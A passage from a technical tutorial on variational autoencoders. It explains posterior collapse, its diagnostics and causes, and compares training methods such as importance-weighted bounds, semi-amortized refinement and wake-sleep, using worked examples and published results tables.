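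The gap disappears if future observations add no information about the state beyond what the encoder already receives. This happens when the state evolves deterministically or when the current observation reveals it. Bayer and colleagues suspect that such cases are common in standard benchmarks, including simulated physics environments, which would explain why several earlier studies found little benefit from giving the encoder future observations.

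PlaNet and SLAC are world models, which are learned simulators that let an agent predict the consequences of its actions. Their encoders see only the current observation and the preceding state. This restriction is a possible source of bias, but its presence alone doesn't show how large the bias is. Good results in a deterministic simulator would not show that the bias is small in traffic, where similar mornings can end with or without a jam.

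## Posterior collapse and the tight bound it produces

When Bayer and colleagues gave an encoder no input, the decoder with the highest ELBO ignored z. VAEs with ordinary encoders often reach the same state, called posterior collapse, in which the posterior of some or all latent variables equals the prior. A collapsed model can fit the data well and have a perfectly tight bound, yet its latent variables carry no information about the observations.

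The bound becomes tight for a simple reason. If p(x|z) is the same for every z, averaging it over the prior changes nothing, so p(x|z) = p(x). Bayes' rule then gives

p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(x) = p(z).

A Gaussian encoder can match the standard Gaussian prior exactly by giving every observation a mean of zero and a variance of one. The divergence from q to the posterior is then zero, so the ELBO equals log p(x). The divergence from q to the prior is also zero. At the clinic, such a model would give every patient the prior probability of flu, 0.1, whether or not they had a cough.

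Collapse can also affect some latent variables and not others. In the two-bit example, the decoder that copies z₁ leaves z₂ a fair coin whatever x is, so z₂ has collapsed and z₁ has not. The variables have to be considered together, as the XOR decoder shows. Given x, each latent bit is still a fair coin, but the pair's posterior differs from its prior because x determines whether the bits match.

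In *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) distinguish model collapse, where the true posterior equals the prior, from inference collapse, where q equals the prior. If only inference has collapsed, the bound is still loose, because the true posterior depends on x and q does not. When the model collapses too, both equal the prior and the gap closes.

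### Detecting collapse

The simplest check for collapse is each coordinate's average divergence from q to the prior. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, count a coordinate as collapsed if its divergence is below a threshold ε for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the observations. Another common measure is the number of active units, which are coordinates whose encoder mean has a variance above 0.01 across the data.

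A positive divergence does not prove that z is in use, since an encoder could output the same distribution for every x and still be far from the prior. The mutual information between x and z under the encoder corrects for this:

I_q = E_data[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)),

where q(z) is the average of q(z|x) over the data. He and colleagues saw the difference on Yelp reviews. Early in one training run the divergence rose while the mutual information stayed small, and the model later collapsed.

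All these measures describe the encoder, so they can be badly wrong about the true posterior if q approximates it poorly, as Melis, György and Blunsom (2020) point out in *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse*. A good ELBO doesn't rule out collapse either. In *λ-VAE*, Demisse (2026) trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 photographs with a decoder that predicts each pixel from the previous ones. The model scored a respectable 3.518 bits per color value although 378 of its 512 latent variables had effectively collapsed.

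### One latent variable and one measurement

Collapse can occur even when inference is exact. Suppose a measurement x has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is x = wz + noise, with a standard Gaussian prior on z and a fixed noise variance v. The model's distribution for x is Gaussian with variance w² + v. The likelihood is highest when this variance is as close to 1 as possible, so the best weight satisfies

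w² = max(0, 1 − v).

If v is below 1, the latent variable supplies the missing variance. If v is 1.2, the noise alone produces too much variance and any use of z would add more, so the best model does not use it.

The true posterior is a Gaussian with mean wx/(w² + v) and variance v/(w² + v). A linear encoder can output this distribution exactly for any w, so with the best encoder the inference gap is zero everywhere and the ELBO has the same maximum as the likelihood.

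| Noise variance v | Best w² | Information in z (nats) | Average log p(x) | Inference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.151 | −1.419 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.347 | −1.419 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.053 | −1.419 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.427 | 0 |

At v = 1.2, collapse is the exact maximum likelihood solution, so improving the encoder could not change it. The first three rows have identical fit and equally tight bounds, but the amount of information in z differs by a factor of more than 20. With a single measurement, even learning v would not determine how much information z carries, because every v up to 1 allows a perfect fit.

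### Noise that hides the structure in the data

Lucas and colleagues studied the same effect in probabilistic PCA, which has many measurements and a linear decoder. At the best solution for a fixed v, each latent variable is assigned to a principal direction of the data, whose variance λ is an eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. The variable's squared weight is λ − v if λ exceeds v, and zero otherwise. When λ exceeds v, the variable carries ½ log(λ/v) nats. Raising v therefore switches off the latent variables one at a time, starting with the direction of least variance.

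Many researchers had blamed collapse on the ELBO's penalty for divergence from the prior. But Lucas and colleagues proved that for a linear VAE, the ELBO adds no local maxima to those of the likelihood, because the rotation from the factor analysis example can always narrow the gap without worsening the fit.

Learning v usually removes the problem in the linear case. For example, a model with one latent variable might be fitted to two measurements whose covariance has eigenvalues 1 and 0.2. The best noise variance v is 0.2, and the latent variable accounts for the rest of the variance in the first direction. In a collapsed model, the best v is the average eigenvalue, 0.6, and the log likelihood is 0.29 nats per observation lower. Training can also escape from that point, because the first eigenvalue is greater than 0.6, so even a small weight in that direction improves the fit.

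Deep networks followed this pattern only in part. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latent variables on MNIST. They either fixed v or learned it from various starting values. They counted a variable as collapsed if its divergence was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. The last column gives the training ELBO after they refitted v to the trained network.

| Noise variance during training | Collapsed variables | ELBO with refitted v |
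|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 90% | −1098.2 |
| Fixed at 1 | 27% | −1018.3 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 3% | −1190.8 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 0% | −2090.8 |
| Learned, starting at 10 | 74% | −1022.3 |
| Learned, starting at 1 | 48% | −1011.1 |
| Learned, starting at 0.01 | 23% | −1030.5 |

As the linear theory predicts, more noise led to more collapse. But a low rate of collapse does not indicate a good model, since the best model had lost nearly half its latent variables and the model that kept all of them scored worst. The runs with learned noise all ended with v between about 1.2 and 1.3, yet their collapse rates ranged from 23% to 74% depending on the starting value. The linear theory does not predict this dependence, which suggests that deep VAEs have local optima that the linear model lacks.

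### A threshold for complete collapse

In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that a Gaussian VAE of any architecture collapses completely when v exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. In the example with one measurement, that eigenvalue is 1. They derive this criterion by finding when the collapsed solution is stable, meaning that no small change to the encoder and decoder raises the ELBO.

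They tested it on eight-dimensional Gaussian data with eigenvalues of 1, 0.90, 0.82 and so on, using nonlinear networks and four latent variables. The divergence from the prior fell continuously to zero as v reached 1 and stayed there, but its slope changed abruptly at that point. The linear formula gives a slope of −½ just below the threshold and zero above it. Physicists call this sort of abrupt change at a critical value a phase transition. For CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, after preprocessing, the predicted thresholds are 23.78 and 22.15, and Li and colleagues report that experiments agree with the theory on real data too.

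The synthetic test is mild because Gaussian data require only a linear decoder. With other data, a stable collapsed solution need not be the best one. For example, with 100 equally common observations, each at a squared distance of 50 from the origin along its own axis, the largest eigenvalue is 50/100 = 0.5, so the criterion predicts collapse at v = 1. But a nonlinear decoder that learned to reproduce each observation would improve reconstruction by about 25 nats, while the information in z would lower the bound by only about 5 nats. Li and colleagues describe the criterion as approximate. It indicates when training that starts near the collapsed solution will stay there.

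### Decoders that can manage without z

Collapse is most severe in models of text. Their decoders are usually autoregressive, so they predict each word from the words before it as well as from z. Any distribution over sequences can be written as a product of predictions from the earlier words alone, so a strong enough decoder can fit the data without z. In 2015, Bowman and colleagues documented that VAEs with recurrent decoders mostly ignored their latent variables, and that weakening the decoder, for instance by hiding some of its input, made it use them more. They and others attributed the collapse to difficult optimization. Early in training q carries little information, and setting it to the prior is an easy way to avoid the divergence penalty.

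Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argue that most such models should ignore z even if optimization is perfect. Their argument treats the VAE as a code for sending x to a receiver. The sender first transmits z, at a cost of −log p(z), and then x given z, at a cost of −log p(x|z). Because the sender draws z from q, the choice of z can itself carry a second message, which the receiver recovers by running the same encoder. This refunds −log q(z|x). The average net cost is

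E_q[log q(z|x) − log p(z) − log p(x|z)] = −ELBO.

Averaged over the data, the negative evidence lower bound is at least the entropy of the data plus the average inference gap. A decoder that models the data perfectly without z reaches the entropy and has no gap. A decoder that uses z cannot go below the entropy either, and any difference between q and the posterior raises its average further.

Some informative models have no gap between the bound and the log-likelihood. In the two-bit example, the XOR decoder has a gap, but the decoder that copies z₁ does not. Chen and colleagues' argument therefore depends on their further claim that the gap never closes completely in practical models. That is plausible for a neural network decoder and a Gaussian encoder, but even then the bound favors collapse only as strongly as the gap of the best informative alternative.

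Chen and colleagues used the effect to control what z encodes. They limited the decoder to a small window of neighboring pixels, enough to model texture but not the overall shape of an object, so information about shape has to pass through z. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) instead uses an objective that already includes the length of a complete VAE code, so the autoregressive part can improve the objective only by using z.

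### Latent variables that do not affect the likelihood

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023) prove in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* that the posterior equals the prior if and only if the latent variable is non-identifiable. By this they mean that, at the fitted parameters, the likelihood of the data set is the same for every value of z. Both directions of the proof follow from Bayes' rule, so the theorem is closer to a restatement of collapse than to an explanation of how training leads to it. The theorem does show that collapse requires neither approximate inference nor neural networks.

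Their main example is a model with a two-valued cluster label. The label selects one of two Gaussians, and a flexible network turns a draw from that Gaussian into an observation. They consider 5,000 observations from two well-separated clusters. One maximum likelihood solution matches each label to a different cluster. In another, both labels select the same Gaussian, and the network produces both clusters from it. This second solution fits equally well, but even exact inference would give each label probability ½ for every observation.

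This notion of identifiability is much weaker than the usual one, which requires the distribution of the data to determine the latent variables. The XOR and copying decoders both satisfy the weaker notion, although they predict the same data.

### Can collapse be a global optimum?

Researchers have disagreed about whether collapse is the best solution or a failure to find it. Chen and colleagues expect it at the global optimum, whereas He and colleagues describe it as a local optimum. Specifying the type of decoder resolves much of the disagreement.

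Melis and colleagues prove that a collapsed model can match the data distribution exactly if and only if the data satisfy the independence assumptions built into the decoder. An autoregressive decoder makes no such assumptions, so in principle a collapsed model with one can always match the data distribution. Many image decoders treat the pixels as independent given z. If such a decoder does not use z, it generates every pixel independently and cannot produce a recognizable digit, so full collapse would greatly lower the likelihood.

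For Gaussian decoders, the answer depends on the noise. Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019) distinguish several cases in *The Usual Suspects?*, and the table combines these with the result of Melis and colleagues.

| Decoder | Can full collapse be a global optimum? |
|---|---|
| Gaussian with one fixed variance | Yes, if the variance is too large |
| Gaussian with one learned variance | No, unless equal, independent Gaussian noise already describes the data |
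| Gaussian with a variance that a network computes from z | The ELBO has no maximum and can grow without limit toward a nearly collapsed solution |
| Independent pixels given z | Only if the pixels are independent in the data |
| Autoregressive | Yes, with a perfect fit |

In the third case, the model places an infinitely sharp peak on a single observation and spreads the rest of its probability widely. Dai and colleagues also point out a harmless kind of collapse. If a model has more latent variables than it needs, the best solution sets the surplus ones to the prior, and the remaining ones still describe the data accurately.

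### Bad local optima in deep networks

A Gaussian decoder with a learned variance can still collapse if training stops at a poor local optimum. Dai and colleagues prove that a tiny nonlinearity is enough to create one. Their decoder is linear except that it sets outputs with magnitude below some α to zero and moves larger ones toward zero by α. The data are two points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the model has one latent variable, z. The global optimum reconstructs both points perfectly, but the collapsed solution is also a local optimum. Near it, the weights are so small that almost every z produces an output of zero, so increasing them slightly doesn't help.

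For these data, the largest eigenvalue is 2 and the collapsed solution has a noise variance of 1. A linear decoder would escape this solution, and the criterion of Li and colleagues predicts no collapse. The threshold can therefore also be wrong in this direction when the decoder is nonlinear.

Dai and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in deep networks. They trained ordinary autoencoders, which have no prior or divergence penalty, with 1 to 10 hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST. As they added layers, the reconstruction error on the training images first fell and then rose. A deeper network can represent everything a shallower one can, so the rise must come from optimization. Convolutional networks showed the same trend, and so did residual networks, whose shortcut connections are meant to make deep networks easier to train.

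In a VAE that learns its noise variance v, a large reconstruction error leads to a large v. Dai and colleagues prove that for a broad class of VAEs, some finite v is enough to make the collapsed solution better than the current one. A network that reconstructs badly may therefore learn a high v and then stop using its latent variables. On CelebA, the deeper VAEs had higher errors and more encoder variances near 1. This is consistent with that sequence, although depth also changes many other things about training.

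### An encoder that lags behind the posterior

He et al. looked for the cause of posterior collapse in the order of events during training. At the start, z and x are almost independent under both the encoder and the model. The likelihood part of the decoder's gradient can make them dependent, which moves the true posterior away from the prior. The other part pulls the true posterior toward q, and therefore back toward the prior if q is still near it.

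They tested this on 20,000 artificial sequences of ten words, using a VAE with one latent variable so that they could compute the true posterior mean numerically. For 500 validation sequences, they plotted that mean against the encoder's mean. Both began at zero for every sequence. The posterior means then spread out while the encoder's hardly moved, and later the posterior means returned to zero. This is unusually direct evidence that the decoder adapted to the encoder, because the posterior had begun to carry information and then lost it.

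Their remedy is to train the encoder almost to convergence before each decoder update, which took roughly 30 to 100 encoder updates. They return to ordinary training once the mutual information stops rising, usually within five passes through the data. The table compares results on two text data sets with those of a language model without latent variables. Each VAE has 32 latent variables. Annealing, the standard remedy, raises the weight on the divergence from the prior gradually from a small value to 1. The first score is an estimated negative log-likelihood in nats, so lower is better.

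| Data set | Training | Negative log-likelihood | Divergence from prior | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | Language model | 328.0 | – | – |
| Yahoo | Ordinary VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Yahoo | Annealing | 328.6 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Yahoo | Extra encoder updates | 328.2 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Yahoo | Both | 326.7 | 5.7 | 15.0 |
| Yelp | Language model | 358.1 | – | – |
| Yelp | Ordinary VAE | 358.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
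| Yelp | Annealing | 357.9 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Yelp | Extra encoder updates | 356.9 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Yelp | Both | 355.9 | 3.8 | 11.3 |

The extra updates prevented collapse and improved the fit on both data sets, so the collapsed models were not global optima. The gains were small, though. On Yahoo, the extra updates alone did not beat the language model, and the two methods together beat it by only 1.3 nats out of 328. Training took two to four times as long as for an ordinary VAE. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) accepts the diagnosis but describes the extra updates as too slow, and uses batch normalization in the encoder instead.

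Lag does not explain every case. In *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, Song, Kim and Lee (2025) compared the same method with others on images. The share of active units rose from 0.47 to 0.63 on CelebA, but only from 0.16 to 0.19 on MNIST, and it stayed at 0.06 on OMNIGLOT.

### When collapse is an adaptation to the encoder

Two models can collapse for opposite reasons. In Bayer and colleagues' example, ignoring z made the fit much worse, and the only benefit was removing the inference gap. In the example with v = 1.2, maximum likelihood requires the model to ignore z. Both models end with w = 0 and a tight bound, so the final weight and gap are not enough to identify the cause.

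These cases differ in whether the collapse would persist with better inference. If the decoder starts to use z when it trains with a more accurate q, and the likelihood improves, then the model had adapted to its encoder. This happens in the text models of He and colleagues, but not when collapse comes from too much fixed noise or when surplus latent variables are lost. The local optima of Dai and colleagues are a different kind of failure, since in their two-point example training can get stuck at the collapsed solution even if every observation has its own freely chosen Gaussian.

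Collapse is harder to classify when models that use z and models that ignore it have the same likelihood, as can happen when an autoregressive decoder may fit the data perfectly either way. If q cannot match the posterior of any model that uses z, the collapsed model has the higher bound because its gap is smaller. The encoder has then determined the outcome without any loss of fit, as when the decoder in the two-bit example moved from XOR to copying.

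Several causes can also reinforce each other. Melis and colleagues describe a loop in which a poor q makes the gradients noisier, and noisier gradients make it harder to improve q. Collapse ends both problems, because a decoder that ignores z is unaffected by the randomness in its samples, and the inference gap disappears. A remedy for one cause may therefore fail because another is enough to sustain the collapse. So Melis and colleagues combine a tighter bound that uses several samples of z with a constraint on the mutual information, which they estimate from the true posterior rather than from q.

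### What the remedies restore

Remedies for collapse put information into z, but they do not ensure that the information is correct. If XOR generated the data and a method required z to carry log 2 nats about x, a decoder that copies z₁ instead of computing the XOR would fully meet that requirement.

Annealing changes the path of training but not the final objective, which is still the ordinary ELBO. With v = 1.2, the optimum is therefore still w = 0. Lucas and colleagues found that deep VAEs typically collapsed again once the KL weight returned to 1. Dai and colleagues add that a low weight early in training cannot help a network that reconstructs badly for other reasons.

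Free bits, another common remedy, penalizes the divergence only above a set amount. Suppose the model with v = 1.2 gets 0.5 nats free. Using the whole allowance improves the reconstruction without adding to the penalty, and the best choice is then w² = 0.63. The latent variable now carries 0.5 nats about x. But the model predicts a variance of 1.83 for data whose variance is 1, its average log-likelihood falls from the collapsed model's −1.427 to −1.495, and the inference gap grows from zero to 0.17 nats.

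Permanently lowering the weight on the divergence has a similar drawback. With a weight of 0.2 on Yahoo, He and colleagues obtained about 20 active units, but the negative log-likelihood rose to 332.2, worse than with no latent variables. The encoder's outputs as a group had moved away from the prior, so the decoder trained on values of z that the prior seldom produces.

Wang and colleagues instead change the decoder so that different values of z always give different distributions of x. This rules out exact collapse but not near collapse. In the example with one measurement, any nonzero w meets the requirement, but with v = 1.2 the likelihood keeps rising as w shrinks toward zero.

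Song and colleagues argue that a single threshold for collapse is too crude because some images need much more information in z than others. They define local collapse with a threshold that depends on x, but don't specify its form. Their method draws a z, decodes it, encodes the result and penalizes the distance between the original z and the encoder's mean. On OMNIGLOT, the share of active units rose from 0.06 to 0.86 and the mutual information from 2.11 to 3.32 nats. On MNIST, the share of active units rose from 0.16 to 0.66, but the mutual information did not increase (3.96 nats before, 3.90 after). The same information may have been spread over more coordinates, or the estimates may have reached a ceiling, since nearly every method scored about 3.9. The penalty also rewards the decoder for producing images from which this particular encoder can recover z, which further pushes the model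 to suit its encoder.

Demisse traces collapse to two linked problems. As a coordinate's variance approaches 1, the reconstruction gradient can fade faster than the pull toward the prior, and the sampling noise hides more of what the encoder computes. Demisse proposes variance equalization, which samples z = μ + σ^λ ε with λ above 1 to shrink the noise when σ is below 1, but keeps the original σ in the divergence penalty. The number of active units rose from 14 to 29 out of 30 on MNIST and from 17 to 30 on OMNIGLOT.

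The objective is not a lower bound on log p(x), because the penalty no longer describes the distribution that z is sampled from. At the strongest setting reported for MNIST, the sampling variance is about 0.01. If σ is near 0.4, as Demisse reports, the penalty omits about 1.3 nats per coordinate, or 39 nats in all. The reported negative ELBO is 78.4, compared with 97.2 for the standard VAE. If that score uses the same reduced penalty as training, the correct figure is about 118, which is worse than the standard VAE. Demisse acknowledges that generation can suffer. On OMNIGLOT, the strongest setting gave the sharpest reconstructions but much poorer images when z was sampled from the prior. A milder setting kept 29 of the 30 units active and produced better samples than the standard VAE.

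## Training methods that limit the distortion

A decoder adapts to its encoder because it trains on values of z drawn from q. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2019) compares the decoder's ELBO gradient with the gradient of log p(x). Both are averages of ∇θ log p(x, z), the first over q and the second over the true posterior, so the distortion comes entirely from the distribution of z. Methods that limit it make q more accurate, reweight its samples, give the encoder a separate objective, or fit the decoder without using q.

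### More flexible families

A normalizing flow applies several invertible transformations to a draw z₀ from the encoder's Gaussian, and the density of the result follows from the change-of-variables formula,

log q(z|x) = log q₀(z₀|x) − Σ_t log|det J_t|,

where J_t is the Jacobian of transformation t. The rest of the ELBO stays as it was. For the sheared mechanism, one linear transformation is enough, because the posterior is a correlated Gaussian, and the 0.347-nat penalty on the true decoder disappears.

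Each sample now requires computing the transformations and their determinants, so designers choose transformations whose determinants are easy to compute, which restricts what a single transformation can do. The gains in fit that Cremer, Li and Duvenaud measured were small or absent. With a flow, the encoder must still predict good settings for every x in one pass.

### Refining q for each observation

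Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, use the encoder's output only as a starting point. Let λ be the means and variances that define q for one observation. A training step then has three parts:

1. The encoder outputs λ₀.
2. K steps of gradient ascent refine it, λ_{k+1} = λ_k + α∇_λ ELBO(λ_k, θ).
3. The gradient of the refined bound, ELBO(λ_K, θ), updates both the decoder and the encoder.

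In the third part, the gradient passes back through all the refinement steps. This requires second derivatives of the ELBO, which Kim and colleagues approximate by comparing gradients at two nearby points. Backpropagating through the steps also adds a term to the decoder's gradient, (dλ_K/dθ)∇_λ ELBO, which favors decoders for which K steps of refinement work well. The term vanishes if refinement has converged, but with few steps the decoder can still adapt to the inference procedure.

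Refinement removed most of the inference gap on artificial five-word sequences with a known decoder. The estimated negative log-likelihood was 19.63 nats. With the true decoder held fixed, the negative ELBO was 21.77 nats for an ordinary encoder and 20.13 nats for the semi-amortized one.

The table gives results for Yahoo text. All scores except the language model's are negative ELBOs, so the other models' true negative log-likelihoods may be lower.

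| Training | Negative log-likelihood (nats) | Divergence from prior |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without z | 329.1 | – |
| Ordinary VAE | 330.2 | 0.01 |
| 20 steps from a random start | 330.8 | 0.41 |
| 20 steps from the encoder, no gradient through the steps | 330.5 | 7.80 |
| 20 steps from the encoder, gradient through the steps | 327.5 | 7.19 |

The last row's advantage could have come from a better search at test time, with no change in the decoder. To check, Kim and colleagues discarded the ordinary VAE's encoder and ran 40 refinement steps on each test text. This lowered the VAE's perplexity (the exponential of the negative log-likelihood per word) only from 62.7 to 62.3, while the semi-amortized model reached 60.4, so the decoders themselves were different. On OMNIGLOT the gain was much smaller, from 90.43 to 90.05 nats.

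Every refinement step requires another backward pass through the decoder, which takes a lot of computation for the recurrent and pixel-by-pixel decoders used here. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that refinement addresses only the amortization gap. In the coughing patient example, even a perfect search over independent distributions would still assign probability 1 to one illness.

### Importance-weighted bounds

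Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, keep the Gaussian encoder and change the bound. They draw K samples from q, give each the weight w_k = p(x, z_k)/q(z_k|x), and maximize

L_K = E[log((w₁ + … + w_K)/K)].

When K = 1, L_K is the ELBO. Each weight has expectation p(x) under q, provided that q has nonzero density wherever the posterior does. Because the logarithm is concave, the expected logarithm of the average weight is at most the logarithm of its expectation, so L_K cannot exceed log p(x).

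The same property explains why more samples tighten the bound. Averaging K weights gives the same result as taking the mean of every subset of m of them and then averaging those means. The logarithm of that average is at least the average of the subset means' logarithms, so L_K ≥ L_m whenever K ≥ m.

A noisy version of the XOR model shows how the number of samples affects the choice between decoders. Suppose x equals z₁ XOR z₂ with probability 0.8 and is flipped otherwise. The best independent q for the ELBO makes both bits fair coins, so every weight is 0.8 or 0.2. The gap is 0.223 nats with one sample, 0.040 with five and 0.004 with 50. A decoder that copies z₁ with the same noise has the same likelihood and no gap, so its advantage over the true model equals the true model's gap and nearly vanishes with 50 samples.

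Drawing more samples leaves the best bound for the coughing patient at −2.506. The best independent q samples only "flu alone" or "both illnesses", and both outcomes have weight 0.0816. Their average is 0.0816 for every K, although p(x) is 0.1536, because q never samples "bronchitis alone". An independent q that covers both single illnesses must also sample "neither". All K samples can then be "neither", which makes the logarithm minus infinity, and therefore L_K too. Burda and colleagues' proof that L_K converges to log p(x) assumes that p(x, z)/q(z|x) is bounded, which is not true here.

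The decoder's gradient becomes a weighted average,

Σ_k w̃_k ∇θ log p(x, z_k), where w̃_k = w_k/(w₁ + … + w_K).

Importance weighting gives little weight to samples that are improbable under the posterior. *Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders* (Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud, 2017) shows that the method can also be read as maximizing the ordinary ELBO with a more complex q. To sample from this q, one draws K candidates from the encoder and keeps one with probability proportional to its weight.

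The amount of computation grows in proportion to K, the number of samples. Burda and colleagues reduce it by computing all K weights but backpropagating through only one sample, drawn at random in proportion to its weight. This saves about two thirds of the arithmetic when K is large, but it makes the gradient noisier.

The main comparison includes a VAE that averages 50 samples of the ordinary ELBO, which reduces gradient noise without tightening the bound. The scores are estimated negative log-likelihoods on test images.

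| Training | MNIST | Active units | OMNIGLOT | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO, 1 sample | 86.76 | 19 | 108.11 | 28 |
| ELBO, 50 samples | 86.35 | 20 | 107.80 | 28 |
| Importance-weighted, 5 samples | 85.54 | 22 | 106.12 | 34 |
| Importance-weighted, 50 samples | 84.78 | 25 | 104.67 | 41 |

In a second experiment, Burda and colleagues continued training their importance-weighted MNIST model with the ELBO. Its negative log-likelihood rose from 84.78 to 86.02, and two units became inactive. Switching a trained VAE to the importance-weighted bound lowered its negative log-likelihood from 86.76 to 84.88 and activated three more units. Training with the ELBO thus moved a model away from a better fit it had already reached, so an unlucky initialization cannot explain the worse result.

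### Why a tighter bound can train a worse encoder

Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018), in *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better*, found that raising K, the number of samples in each estimate of the bound, can harm the encoder. They measure the quality of a gradient estimate by its signal-to-noise ratio, the size of its mean divided by its standard deviation. When M independent estimates of the bound are averaged, this ratio scales as √(MK) for the decoder but as √(M/K) for the encoder, where it falls as K rises.

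The reason is that a nearly tight bound hardly depends on q. For large K,

L_K ≈ log p(x) − Var(w)/(2K p(x)²).

For the noisy XOR with five samples, this formula gives a gap of 0.036 nats, close to the exact 0.040. Only the second term depends on the encoder, so the encoder's expected gradient shrinks like 1/K, while the noise shrinks only like 1/√K. Using 64 samples in a single bound therefore gives the encoder's gradient a signal-to-noise ratio about 64 times lower than using them in 64 separate ELBOs. The decoder avoids this problem because its expected gradient approaches the gradient of log p(x), which is generally not zero.

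With more samples, the encoder's expected gradient points more toward the q with the least variable importance weights, which is the right target for estimating p(x). But in a 20-dimensional Gaussian model with known gradients, the noise in the gradient estimates outweighed this advantage.

A poor encoder eventually hurts the decoder too, because if one sample has nearly all the weight, the weighted average is little better than a single draw. Rainforth and colleagues therefore trained the two networks on different bounds. With 64 samples per MNIST image, the decoder used one bound with all 64, while the encoder used the average of four bounds with 16 samples each. The test value of the 64-sample bound improved from −86.11 to −85.68, even though the standard method maximizes that bound. The estimated log-likelihood was about the same, at −84.40 ± 0.17 compared with −84.52 ± 0.02 for the standard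 method.

The ordinary VAE had the smallest mismatch between encoder and posterior in these experiments. Rainforth and colleagues caution that this may only mean that the VAE had learned a simpler model, for which inference is easier.

A later gradient estimator by Tucker and colleagues applies the reparameterization trick a second time, and *Importance Weighted Hierarchical Variational Inference* (2019) reports that this solves the falling-ratio problem. The estimator requires latent variables that are smooth functions of noise. *Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow* (Le, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the problem remains for discrete latent variables.

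### Weighting the steps of a refinement

The refinement procedure produces a series of distributions, q₀ to q_k, and normally uses only the last. Shu and colleagues draw one sample from each, compute its weight, and train the decoder on the logarithm of the weighted average, log Σ π_i w_i, where the π_i are nonnegative and sum to one. The samples are dependent because each step of the search uses the previous sample, but the objective is still a lower bound on log p(x), since each weight averages to p(x) whatever the earlier samples were.

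This buffered method needs no more forward passes through the decoder than ordinary refinement. Sending the gradient through one sample chosen by weight keeps the compute for the backward pass the same too. The table compares the method with three alternatives that use the same decoder architecture. The last column is the ELBO after 500 refinement steps on each test image, so little amortization gap remains.

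| Data set | Training | Estimated log-likelihood | Refined ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGLOT | Ordinary VAE | −89.83 | −89.88 |
| OMNIGLOT | Refinement | −89.65 | −89.73 |
| OMNIGLOT | Importance-weighted | −89.02 | −89.89 |
| OMNIGLOT | Buffered | −88.80 | −90.24 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary VAE | −1733.86 | −1736.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Refinement | −1710.15 | −1718.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Importance-weighted | −1705.28 | −1710.11 |
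| Fashion-MNIST | Buffered | −1699.44 | −1707.00 |

On OMNIGLOT, the buffered model has the best likelihood of the four models but the worst ELBO. Its gap is 1.44 nats, compared with 0.05 for the ordinary VAE, and Shu and colleagues infer that a Gaussian approximates its learned posteriors poorly. On Fashion-MNIST, the same model comes first on both measures.

### Wake-sleep

The wake-sleep algorithm of 1995, a precursor of the VAE, trains the encoder and decoder on different objectives. In the wake phase, it takes a real observation x, draws z from the encoder, and adjusts the decoder to make the pair more probable. In the sleep phase, it draws z from the prior and x from the decoder, then trains the encoder to predict z from x. The encoder therefore learns from examples whose latent values are known exactly.

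The sleep phase minimizes KL(p(z|x) ‖ q(z|x)), the reverse of the divergence in the ELBO. This divergence is infinite if q gives zero probability to anything that has positive probability under the posterior, so the encoder learns to cover the whole posterior. For the coughing patient, the best independent q gives each illness its correct probability of 0.531. But it also samples "neither illness" 22% of the time, even though that outcome has zero probability under the posterior.

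The wake phase updates the decoder with the same gradient as the ELBO, E_q[∇θ log p(x, z)], which is still biased whenever q differs from the posterior. If the clinic's model allowed a small chance of a cough without either illness, training on the "neither" samples would wrongly raise that chance. The sleep phase is also biased, because early in training the observations the model generates look little like real ones.

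The wake and sleep phases also do not optimize the same objective. Zhang and colleagues point out that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and that a sleep update may not improve the ELBO. *On the Locality of the Natural Gradient for Deep Learning* (2020) derives the algorithm as an approximation to gradient descent that is good only if the sleep phase runs to convergence before each wake update. The tutorial by Kim and colleagues nonetheless reports that the algorithm works well in practice.

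*Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (Bornschein and Bengio, 2014) corrects the decoder's update by drawing K samples from q and averaging their gradients with the weights w̃_k. The result is the decoder gradient of the importance-weighted bound. The "neither" samples now have almost no weight, and the chance that five samples are all of this kind is about 1 in 2,000. The original wake-sleep algorithm corresponds to K = 1, where the single weight is always 1, so there is no correction. Some bias remains for finite K because the method divides by an estimate of p(x).

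The encoder can learn from the same weighted samples of real observations, from the sleep phase, or from both. Bornschein and Bengio tested the method on MNIST with layers of binary latent variables, using five samples per image in most runs. The scores are estimated negative log-likelihoods.

| Latent layers | Wake-sleep | Reweighted, independent units in q | Reweighted, dependent units in q |
|---|---|---|---|
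| One, of 200 | 116.3 | 103.1 | 95.0 |
| Three, of 200 each | 101.3 | 90.1 | 88.9 |

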